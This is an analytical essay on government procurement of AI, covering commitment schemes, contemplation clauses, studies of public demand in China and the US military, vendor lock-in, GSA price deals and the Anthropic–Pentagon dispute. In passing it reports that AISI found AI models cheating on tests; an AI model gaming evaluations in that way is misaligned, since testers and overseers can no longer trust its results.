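AI chips resemble vaccines in that both need expensive manufacturing, which a supplier has to arrange before it knows how much it will sell. But a firm that has built a software tool for one department can supply the next without building another factory. For software, a commitment would therefore mostly have to pay for development, which is where the vaccine scheme achieved least.

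AI also changes much faster than pneumococcal disease. A vaccine that met the 2009 specification was still worth buying ten years later. AISI once estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI agents can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, if a department wrote a specification in 2026 to match the best agent of that year, an agent that met it would handle tasks only an eighth as long as the best agents could by 2028.

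Chips can fall behind in the same way. Suppose the performance of the best chips doubles every two years, and the government ordered a chip 50% faster than the best one available in June 2026. By early 2028, about 20 months later, the best chips on the market would be 78% faster than those of June 2026. The government's new chip would meet its specification exactly but be about 16% slower than the best on the market.

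The government could require a product to beat the best alternative on the day of delivery, but the supplier would have to guess what its rivals will make. That would lower q, perhaps below the point where the supplier invests. DSIT has chosen to buy in stages, with £150 million now and £250 million later, and says it will adapt the supercomputer's requirements as technology advances. Staging is sensible because officials can write the second specification when they know more. The right to adapt is useful for the government, but the promise would be worth little if officials used that right to change what they had promised to buy.

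A government buying software should probably specify the result and leave the technology open. DSIT did this in the planning tender by setting a target of halving the processing time for simple applications. Planning officers will still want faster processing in 2028, whichever model the tool uses. The buyer also has to set a quality standard, because a tool that approved every application instantly would meet the time target.

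Someone independent also has to decide whether a product passes. Gavi could rely on the World Health Organization and years of clinical trials, but no comparable body certifies tools for planning or benefits. Even expert testers can pass a system that should fail, as AISI found when models cheated. A department could reduce this risk by paying partly for use, as the vaccine scheme did in its final step. A supplier would then earn less if its tool passed the test but planning officers disliked it and used it less.

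### Contemplation clauses

In recommendation 43, Clifford proposed dealing with ageing specifications in another way, by adding "contemplation" clauses to contracts that oblige the contractor to regularly assess and adopt newer technology. For example, a firm that supplies a tool for summarising medical records might have to compare its model with the latest ones every six months and switch if another is clearly more accurate at a similar cost.

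The Procurement Act lets a buyer change an existing contract if the contract clearly provided for the change and the contract's overall nature stays the same. Without such a clause, the buyer might have to hold a new competition to get a better model, or stay with the old one.

But a contractor that sells its own model has little reason to find that a rival's is better, though this is only a small problem with firms that build tools on other companies' models. The buyer therefore needs its own test cases or an outside assessor. Someone also has to pay for the switch and check that the new model doesn't introduce errors. Clifford did not address these details, and DSIT did not mention the clauses in its progress update a year later.

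The clause also makes the purchase less valuable to the supplier. In the earlier example, if the startup expected to spend £1 million on updates during the contract, its profit from the government would fall from £5 million to £4 million, and q would have to reach 37.5% instead of 30%. The government can make up for this by paying more or sharing the cost of updates. The clause would often be worth the extra money, since the government would otherwise be using an outdated tool for years.

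A contemplation clause works only if the buyer's systems allow a change of model. Arondite's defence contract is meant to let the armed forces switch between models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), an AI-assisted article. A chip is much harder to swap once it is in a supercomputer, so the government has to rely more on buying hardware in stages.

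### When the purchase never comes

In an October 2025 notice, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, told suppliers that it would soon open a tender for the hardware of a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh and offered to meet vendors at a large supercomputing conference (UKRI, 2025). Ministers also said in June 2026 that the tender would start soon. But in a revised version of the notice, UKRI said that it would not go ahead with the procurement, cited an exemption from the Procurement Act, and told suppliers to disregard the rest of the text.

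UKRI may have had a good reason for the change, and it may still buy the machine by another route, perhaps from some of the same vendors. But any vendor that had assigned engineers to prepare for an open competition did at least some of that work for nothing. A large company can absorb that loss more easily than a startup that has turned down other work.

In the earlier example, a startup that builds the tool and gets no government order loses £1.5 million. Officials can easily overlook this loss because the government doesn't pay it directly, but the government suffers later when firms stop believing its officials. Suppose a firm judges officials by their record, and four of the last ten needs they described led to a purchase. The firm puts q at 40% and builds. If the next five needs lead to no purchases, the record falls to four out of fifteen, or 27%, and the firm won't build for the sixth,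 even if the government intends to buy. Firms may also judge the government as a whole, so when one department describes needs and doesn't buy, other departments can find it harder to attract suppliers.

Officials can limit the damage by saying how far each plan has got. A company can plan sensibly if it knows that a department has identified a problem but has no budget for it yet. Officials should also tell companies promptly when a plan falls through. UKRI could correct its signal because it had published one. In a standing partnership, officials may mention a need to a product team in a private meeting. If the department later drops the idea, nobody has to publish a correction, and the company may keep building a product that the department no longer wants.

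## Does government demand change what AI companies build?

Government demand can change what small AI firms build. The best evidence comes from police contracts in China and research awards from the US Air Force. A company like OpenAI earns most of its money from other customers, so governments mainly influence where its products run and how special versions behave. Economists have studied purchases and research contracts, but apparently not standing partnerships on their own, so the findings apply to partnerships only by analogy.

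### Police data in China

A police force that hires a facial-recognition firm usually has to give it video. The firm can train its algorithms on that video, then use them in products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers around a store. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether this happens in China.

The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese firms have to register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists could count what each firm released. They used a machine-learning model to sort the products into commercial, government and general-purpose software.

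A police contract also brings money, reputation and contacts, any of which could help a firm develop more products. To isolate the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues compared two groups of firms that had all won police or other public security contracts. One group was 387 firms whose first contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person, and the other was 532 firms whose first contract came from an area with few. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. Over the next three years, the firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% on the pre-contract level.

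Areas with more cameras might also be richer or better connected, so the economists checked other explanations:

- **Money:** They controlled for the value of the contract, the wealth of the area and the tasks in the contract.
- **Reputation:** They looked only at firms whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. A new contract says little about the quality of such a firm.
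- **Connections:** They left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then all contracts in a firm's home province.

The effect remained after each check, which makes data the most likely explanation. But Beraja and colleagues couldn't see what data each firm received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. Their model also identified a product's intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, and they counted products without knowing each one's revenue. Police video is also unusually valuable for facial recognition. A company that trains language models on much of the public internet may gain less from a government's data.

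The British memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind grant no access to public data, the one benefit whose effect this study isolated.

### Asking for ideas or specifying a product

In Clifford's recommendation 33, officials share their challenges with product teams. The US Air Force has tested, more or less by accident, how precisely officials should describe what they want.

The Air Force gives research contracts to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. It traditionally asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two approaches using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won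 an SBIR award.

Three evaluators scored each application, and the Air Force funded those above a cutoff that depended on its budget. A firm just above the cutoff is probably about as good as one just below it, so later differences between them are likely to come from the award. Howell and colleagues compared winners with losers in each kind of competition, giving the most weight to firms near the cutoff.

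| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Unusually original patent | +7 points | No effect |
| More SBIR awards | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

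The size of the awards can't explain this, because open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for specified ones. Howell and colleagues think the open competitions let firms point out uses for their technology that the military didn't know about, and that a startup could then show investors that a very large customer was interested. Winning a specified award may have made a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards. The Defense Department considers repeat awards undesirable because it can use the technology only by signing a contract outside the programme.

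The open competitions also attracted younger firms, many in places like Silicon Valley, so the Air Force may simply have had better applicants. Howell and colleagues tested this in three ways. They controlled for firms' age, size and technology, and got similar results. Among the specified topics, the vaguer ones led to more patents than the narrow ones. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied for a specified award before trying an open one. Even among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 percentage points.

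The finding that open awards did better than specified ones is more reliable than any of the individual figures, which have wide confidence intervals. A firm's later contract may also be for a different technology from the one it first proposed. One of the economists, Rathje, works for the Air Force, but independent scores and a fixed cutoff leave little room for favouritism.

For recommendation 33, this suggests that officials should describe a problem and let the company choose the product. For example, an official could tell a product team that disabled people wait five months for a decision on their benefits, without asking for a chatbot. But the Air Force's open competitions didn't name a problem, so the study doesn't directly test this approach. It is better evidence for something like i.AI's front door, where companies bring their own ideas, although the Air Force, unlike i.AI, scored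 the ideas and paid for the best ones.

### A standing channel at the Pentagon

The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) comes closer to what Clifford proposed. The Pentagon created it in 2015 to bring in commercial technology companies. DIU publishes military problems without technical requirements, and firms reply with short proposals. Since 2016, it has paid for prototypes from about 6% of proposals. If a prototype succeeds, DIU lists the product in a catalogue that the rest of the Pentagon can buy from.

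*Defence innovation and procurement reform* (Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff, 2026) compared 114 firms in the catalogue with 456 similar defence contractors. A listing raised a firm's chance of winning a defence contract by 11.7 percentage points in the year of the listing and the year after. Controlling for age, size, revenue and patents barely changed the estimate. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listing, and a test using a fake listing date two years earlier found no effect.

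They also estimated that a listing increased the value of a firm's contracts by about 447%, but this number is much less reliable. They measured value on a logarithmic scale, where going from no contracts to $1 million is an increase of 13.8. If 11.7% of the firms did this and nothing else changed, the average would rise by 1.6, close to the estimated increase of 1.7. So nearly all of the increase could come from firms that won some contracts instead of none, with little growth in the size of contracts.

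Another doubt is that DIU lists only successful prototypes, and a firm whose product has just become good enough for the military might have won more contracts anyway. Kapstein and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing listed firms with firms that DIU listed later. The results were similar, though the sample was smaller.

They found no increase in patents. DIU looks for technology that already exists, so it seems to change whom the Pentagon buys from more than what firms invent. But patents are a poor measure of software development, and two years is a short time to get one. A partnership that works like DIU could be useful to a government without changing any company's research.

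The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, separately reviewed six DIU projects and asked officials why the successful ones had worked. The officials mentioned broad problem statements, staff who understood both defence and commercial technology, and frequent contact between DIU, the firms and the soldiers who would use the product. The British memoranda don't provide for such regular contact.

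### Ordinary purchasing in Germany

Unlike DIU, most public buyers usually issue tenders with detailed requirements, which a firm can often meet most easily with something it already sells. In *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026) looked for signs of this in surveys of 23,547 German firms from 2009 to 2023.

They found that when public bodies awarded more contracts in an industry, firms in that industry became slightly less likely to introduce products that were new to the market. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the number of contracts was associated with a fall of 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 16.2%. Existing products also made up a slightly larger share of firms' sales. The economists suspect that specifications are responsible and name software and IT services among the industries where specifications matter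 most.

This is weaker evidence than the Air Force study. The fall in new products is only weakly significant, and the economists knew how many contracts each industry received but not which of the surveyed firms had won them. Something else could have made an industry both less inventive and more dependent on the state. Still, the result fits what happened with the Air Force's specified awards. It also suggests that buying a lot of AI through ordinary tenders is unlikely to produce much new AI.

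### Does public research money displace private research?

If a government pays for a company's research, the company might spend less of its own money. It might also have too few good researchers to do both the government's work and its own. This is a reasonable worry in AI, where companies compete hard for a small number of specialists. But public money could also pay for a laboratory or a skill that makes further private research worthwhile.

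Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, which would make the money look more effective than it is. The economists therefore focused on changes in defence research budgets that followed political events, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001. These changes affected aerospace much more than textiles, for reasons that had little to do with how either industry was performing.

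"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research. It estimated that $3.0 billion of defence research in the US aerospace industry in 2002 led companies to spend another $1.9 billion of their own, or about 64 cents for each public dollar. But it did not compare defence research with other ways of supporting innovation, so a government might get more from spending the money differently.

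Companies add their own money partly because they expect a bigger contract later. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of US government contracts to publicly traded companies. Research contracts led companies, mainly large ones that could also make the final product, to invest more in scientific research. Belenzon and Cioaca think this happened because a company that did well in research could expect a production contract without competing for it. The effect weakened as the government separated research contracts from production contracts.

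Investors seem to agree. Cioaca's dissertation, *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, uses share prices to estimate that a research contract is worth, on average, 19 times the revenue the contract itself could bring. Few companies benefit this much. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that only 7.5% of firms ever received a contract among the most valuable 25%.

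Britain's R&D Procurement Scheme doesn't promise an order, so by this account firms will probably invest less of their own money than they would if an order were likely. A promise to buy from the same firm without competition would be a stronger incentive, but it would shut out any rival with a better product.

### A big customer for a startup, a small one for OpenAI

Recent studies of AI procurement mostly count contracts or examine their terms. They can show how large a customer government is, but not whether a contract changed a product.

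*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 new US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them, or about $2.8 billion a year. In Britain, government contracts for AI projects reached £573 million in the first eight months of 2025, according to *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (Frauscher and Sklar). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

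| Public spending on AI | Amount | As a share of OpenAI's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| US federal contracts, all suppliers, average year | $2.8 billion | 5.6% |
| UK government contracts, all suppliers, January–August 2025 | £573 million | 1.6% |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme, all years | £180 million | 0.5% |

The British percentages are based on an assumed exchange rate of $1.40 to the pound. All three percentages would be small even if OpenAI won every contract, and it doesn't win them all. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions misses some purchases, such as AI tools bought as part of a larger software deal, but it would have to miss a great many for the percentages to be large.

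The American contracts would be worth $91.8 billion if agencies placed every order the contracts allow. Spread over five years, that would be about $18 billion a year, a significant sum even for OpenAI. But agencies don't have to place those orders, and 98.9% of the potential value is in defence. Spending is also growing fast. The annual rate of spending was about seven times higher than in the previous period that Denford and colleagues studied, from January 2022 to September 2023.

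A £2 million contract matters far more to a startup than to OpenAI, which earns that much in about half an hour. Doubleword's £2 million contract with Sovereign AI lasts 18 months, so it brings in about £1.3 million a year. A contract like that would more than double the income of a startup with £1 million of annual sales, and the startup would probably build whatever the government asked for.

In the investment condition from the previous section, a frontier company's private profit already covers the cost of developing its next model, so government demand does not affect whether it builds one. Governments may even have to compete for the company's attention. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a legal dissertation, treats this as a problem for the Pentagon and recommends ways it can use contracts to become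 a more attractive customer.

Public bodies also limit their influence by buying standard products, because a department that buys the same licence as everyone else gives the company no reason to change the product. Frauscher and Sklar observed that public bodies were choosing off-the-shelf licences over custom systems. This is often sensible, because a standard product is cheaper and available immediately.

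### Government versions of large companies' products

A company may still make a special version of its product for a small customer if it can do so cheaply enough. Suppose a company could adapt its model for government use for £20 million and could earn £50 million from the resulting government sales. Adapting the model is worthwhile if the company thinks there is at least a 40% chance of those sales, however much it earns elsewhere. The main obstacle is that the engineers might earn more for the company by working on something else.

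Large AI companies have made versions of their products for government. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which US agencies could run in their own Microsoft commercial or government cloud. This gave agencies more control over security and made it easier to meet federal rules, but the underlying models were the same ones OpenAI sold to businesses.

Anthropic went further in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that work with classified information. Anthropic said it had built them using feedback from its government customers. They were less likely to refuse to handle classified material, and better at understanding intelligence documents and languages important to national security. The customers' needs changed how the models behaved as well as where they ran. Anthropic is the only source for how much the feedback mattered. But government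 demand is the obvious explanation, because ordinary businesses have little use for a model that reads classified documents.

The nearest equivalent in Britain is Google DeepMind's promise to try to develop a version of Gemini based on the national curriculum. Schools in one country are a modest market for Google, but the curriculum is public and adapting Gemini to it is probably cheap.

Requirements for a government version can also spread to products for other customers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the Pentagon the federal government's biggest technology buyer and argues that its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. This is plausible for a security standard, for example, because building one secure product may be cheaper than maintaining two. Requirements for a model that handles classified documents are less likely to spread.

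Governments have also changed frontier models without buying anything. OpenAI and Anthropic made fixes after AISI tested their models, and those fixes benefit all their users. AISI could offer the companies expert knowledge they wanted, and offering such knowledge may give a government more influence over a frontier company than placing a small order.

### Surveillance and other unwanted uses

Government influence over what companies build can also be harmful. In China, the data-rich police contracts increased firms' output of government software by about 2.9 products over three years, or 51.9%, a larger increase than in commercial software. Presumably much of that software helps the authorities watch people. An earlier paper, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2020), argued that the Chinese state's interest in surveillance fits well with promoting AI innovation,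 but potentially at the expense of privacy.

Democracies may have a milder version of this problem. A company that studied American federal contracts would conclude that the government wanted military AI and not much else. In Britain, the defence firm Arondite received £3.1 million of the first £5.1 million from the R&D Procurement Scheme, which is meant to fix public services. Many citizens support defence spending but might not expect this scheme to start with it.

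Defenders of public demand can reply that private customers want surveillance too, since Beraja and colleagues' example of a commercial use is the shop that tracks its customers. Governments can also ask for things the market neglects, such as the voice tools for people with visual impairments in the ElevenLabs memorandum. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, but they have much less control over what a retailer buys. A company can also refuse some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, although refusing can harm the company.

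The reply is convincing only if citizens can find out what their government has asked for. Anyone can read a tender for facial-recognition software and object to it, but if an official mentions the same need to a product team in a private meeting, the public may not hear about it until the product is ready. A government could answer much of this objection by publishing the problems it shares with companies, except the few it must keep secret for security reasons.

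## Who gains bargaining power as the relationship continues?

A government that can't change what a frontier AI company builds can still bargain over the price and how it may use the product. Its bargaining position usually weakens once departments have built their work around one company's tools, because leaving becomes expensive. But a government also has legal powers that other customers lack, and in 2026 the Pentagon used them against Anthropic.

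### From $1 a year to half price

GSA's first price deals with AI companies cost agencies almost nothing. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to each participating federal agency for $1 for a year. The contracted price had been $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million. Anthropic told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that it was working on a similar $1 deal for Claude. In September, xAI agreed to supply its Grok models for 42 cents per agency, in a deal that GSA (2025) said had the lowest price and longest term so far.

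OpenAI's $1 offer expired on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the half-price agreement that replaced it, which runs until the end of 2028 and waives the monthly licence fee of $15 per user. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. The agreement could reach about 23 million because states, localities and tribes can now use it too.

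Anthropic followed on 27 October, offering all levels of government 40% off Claude with no minimum spend (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). By then, about 500 American government organisations were using Claude, and use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year.

GSA puts the savings from its AI deals at about $1.4 billion, and Anthropic's announcement includes an estimate that the new 40% discount will save another $1 billion. To save that much, agencies would have to spend $1.5 billion on products with a list price of $2.5 billion. Denford and colleagues' figures for all new federal AI contracts came to about $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic gave no period for the estimate, so it may cover several years. Savings measured against a list price also overstate the benefit if an agency would never have paid that price.

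A percentage discount also protects a buyer less than a fixed price does. OpenAI charges for usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a task costs $1 at the list price, an agency with a 50% discount pays 50 cents. If a newer model has the same price per token but uses three times as many tokens on that task, the agency pays $1.50 with the same discount. OpenAI offers usage estimates and spending controls, which can prevent a surprise bill but don't make the task cheaper.

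### Why a company sells so cheaply

A company that gives its product away for a year usually hopes to earn the money back later. If it spends £1 million serving a department during the free year and then makes a profit of £500,000 a year, it makes money overall if the department stays as a paying customer for more than two years.

The company also has to consider its rivals. Once OpenAI was charging $1, a competitor that kept charging full price risked letting federal employees spend a year getting used to ChatGPT. Public bodies are also good advertising. When OpenAI announced its new deal, it mentioned that Georgia's Department of Revenue had cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. Training data are probably a smaller motive than they were for the Chinese facial-recognition firms, because OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on what customers enter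 into ChatGPT Enterprise.

Agencies can benefit from a cheap first year too, because they can find out whether a tool is any good before spending much on it. GSA's Laura Stanton described paying for usage as "the next logical step" for agencies that had made AI part of their regular work. Regular use can mean that a trial succeeded, but it can also mean that the agency has become dependent on a mediocre product. An agency can guard against this by testing rival products before it starts paying for usage.

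### How lock-in forms

Lock-in means that a buyer stays with a supplier because switching would cost more than a better offer would save. With AI tools, part of that cost comes from data. After two years, a department may have thousands of saved conversations, tested instructions and records of past errors, all stored in one company's system. Staff habits add to the cost. OpenAI's deal includes webinars and a "Government Academy", and employees who learn on ChatGPT will be slower at first with anything else.

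Integrations, the connections between an AI tool and a department's other systems, are probably the hardest part to replace. Mullins (2026), in *From Customer to Hostage*, describes the same problem with earlier software, the large systems that governments bought to run logistics or finance. These were worth the cost of installing only if they covered everything and changed how people worked, which made them difficult to remove. An AI agent that reads case files, updates records and sends letters could become just as hard to remove. A chat assistant is much easier to replace, because staff can type the same question into another one.

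Security approvals also favour the existing supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects. A rival that hasn't been vetted can't take over quickly, even if its model is better or cheaper.

A department can also lose the knowledge it needs to bargain. Mullins gives the example of a logistics system that the US Air Force started in 2004 with Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation, then cancelled after eight years and a billion dollars. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, traced the failure to people who had "insufficient expertise in what they were buying". A standing partnership can help by teaching officials about the technology, but it can make the problem worse if everything they know comes from one company.

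### When leaving is worth the cost

Suppose a department took an AI tool at a discount that has now ended. Its supplier charges £2 million a year. A rival offers an equally good tool for £1.6 million a year, but moving the data, retraining staff and rebuilding the integrations would cost a one-off £1.5 million.

| Years the department plans for | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
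|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £4.0m | £4.7m | Stay |
| 3 | £6.0m | £6.3m | Stay |
| 4 | £8.0m | £7.9m | Leave |
| 5 | £10.0m | £9.5m | Leave |

The rival would save the department £400,000 a year, so the switch would take three years and nine months to pay for itself. A department with a three-year budget will therefore stay. The incumbent can work this out too, and could raise its price to £2.1 million before the department would do better by leaving.

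The department can therefore save money by making it cheaper to leave, even if it never leaves. If it kept its data in open formats and had its own tests ready for a new tool, it might be able to switch for £600,000. On the same three-year view, the incumbent could then charge no more than £1.8 million.

Rapid progress in AI can make a switch worthwhile sooner by producing a much better rival, but it may also lead the department to doubt that today's cheapest supplier will still be the cheapest in three years and nine months. Officials who expect to switch again soon have less reason to pay for a switch now.

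A low introductory price can still be a good deal overall. If the incumbent had supplied the tool free for the first year, when the rival would have charged £1.6 million, the department could then overpay by £400,000 a year for four years before it had used up the saving.

### What limits the companies' power

GSA bargains for the whole federal government, and its deals have made AI tools available to about 3.5 million employees. A small agency could hardly have got half price from OpenAI on its own. Several frontier developers also want the same customers, and GSA has invited more companies to make offers. Because the OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum spend, an agency that keeps both tools approved can move work from one to the other. States can also use the federal offers, and California has made its own agreements.

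Open-weight models also give a government an alternative to its current supplier. Their developers publish the model for anyone to download and run, so no company can take away or raise the price of a copy the government already has. Even a model eight months behind the best closed ones, the largest gap AISI found in 2025, may be good enough for sorting letters or summarising meetings.

To run an open model, the department has to pay for computers and for people to maintain the system, and it still has to rebuild its integrations. But in the example, if an open model cost £1 million a year to run, the £1.5 million switch would pay for itself in 18 months. The incumbent would know this, so it could lower its price even if the department never switched.

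Competition has limits, though. All these companies offered low introductory prices in 2025, but a year later the two leading ones were charging at least half their usual price. Near-free offers also make it hard for smaller suppliers to compete, which raises separate questions of fair competition.

### "Rewiring the state"

In *Rewiring the state* (3 June 2026), British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined dependence on suppliers across all government technology and named lock-in as one of four barriers to better digital services. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology and depends on a few large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The committee thought the government was "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

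In March 2026 AWS won a ten-year, £472 million contract from the tax authority, HMRC, as the only bidder, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The SIT Committee cited this as an example of market failure. With only one bidder, HMRC had little leverage, and it may not have another chance to bargain until 2036.

The committee was most worried about Palantir, the American data company that supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The contract runs for seven years from 2023 and is reportedly worth £330 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. MPs wanted the government to use a break clause in February 2027 and to publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026. They also called for targets for using a wider range of suppliers and a public dashboard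 showing the terms and break clauses of cloud contracts.

Palantir has replied to such criticism that its software improves results and that its public customers control how it operates. It can also point out that it won the NHS contract in a competition and that nobody has shown a rival to be better, as The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir’s £330M NHS data contract* observes. But the committee said it wasn't questioning the quality of Palantir's products. The NHS could be happy with the platform today and still negotiate the next contract from a weak position.

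In its response, published in October, the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in, with stronger in-house skills and more open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It neither promised to use the Palantir break clause nor ruled it out. Health minister Zubir Ahmed had told MPs that the government would decide later in the year, according to Pulse Today's *Government will ‘decide later this year’ whether to end Palantir NHS contract*.

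The government also said that its financial systems couldn't produce annual figures for spending on digital transformation. This makes bargaining harder. A large supplier knows what it sells to every department, but a government that doesn't know the total can't easily use it to demand a discount or threaten to take all its business elsewhere.

A strategy is a modest response, because officials had recognised the problem at least two years earlier. IT Brew (2024) reported on an internal Cabinet Office paper warning that cloud lock-in could weaken the government's position in future price negotiations.

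None of the committee's three main examples is a leading developer of frontier models, but AI can deepen dependence on cloud companies. For instance, agencies can buy Claude through AWS or Google's cloud. A department that gets its models this way may be able to switch models easily but find it very hard to leave its cloud provider.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious dispute so far between a government and a frontier AI company was about how the government could use the company's product. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI around the same time.

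The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

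In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

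Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

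Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even outside their military work. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

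Amodei argued partly on technical grounds, telling the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it didn't want Anthropic's terms.

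The Pentagon was concerned about who decides how the military operates. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military can't be sure what it can do if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The government also worried that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its models, according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security.

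Both sides had good reasons not to sign a contract on the other's terms. But as the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out, the Pentagon did not end the relationship through ordinary procurement. If it had let the agreement end and bought from someone else, there would have been little to argue about in court.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

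| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation in March 2026 | Declined to suspend it in April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon at first based its risk assessment largely on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. By August it had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk, and that the government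 was still discussing work with the company's Mythos model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential to the Pentagon. In April it left the designation in place, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a risk in continuing to integrate Claude, and that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

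At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a real concern, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic differed from them because the Pentagon did not trust it. Lin had considered this distrust and found that it rested mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the government.

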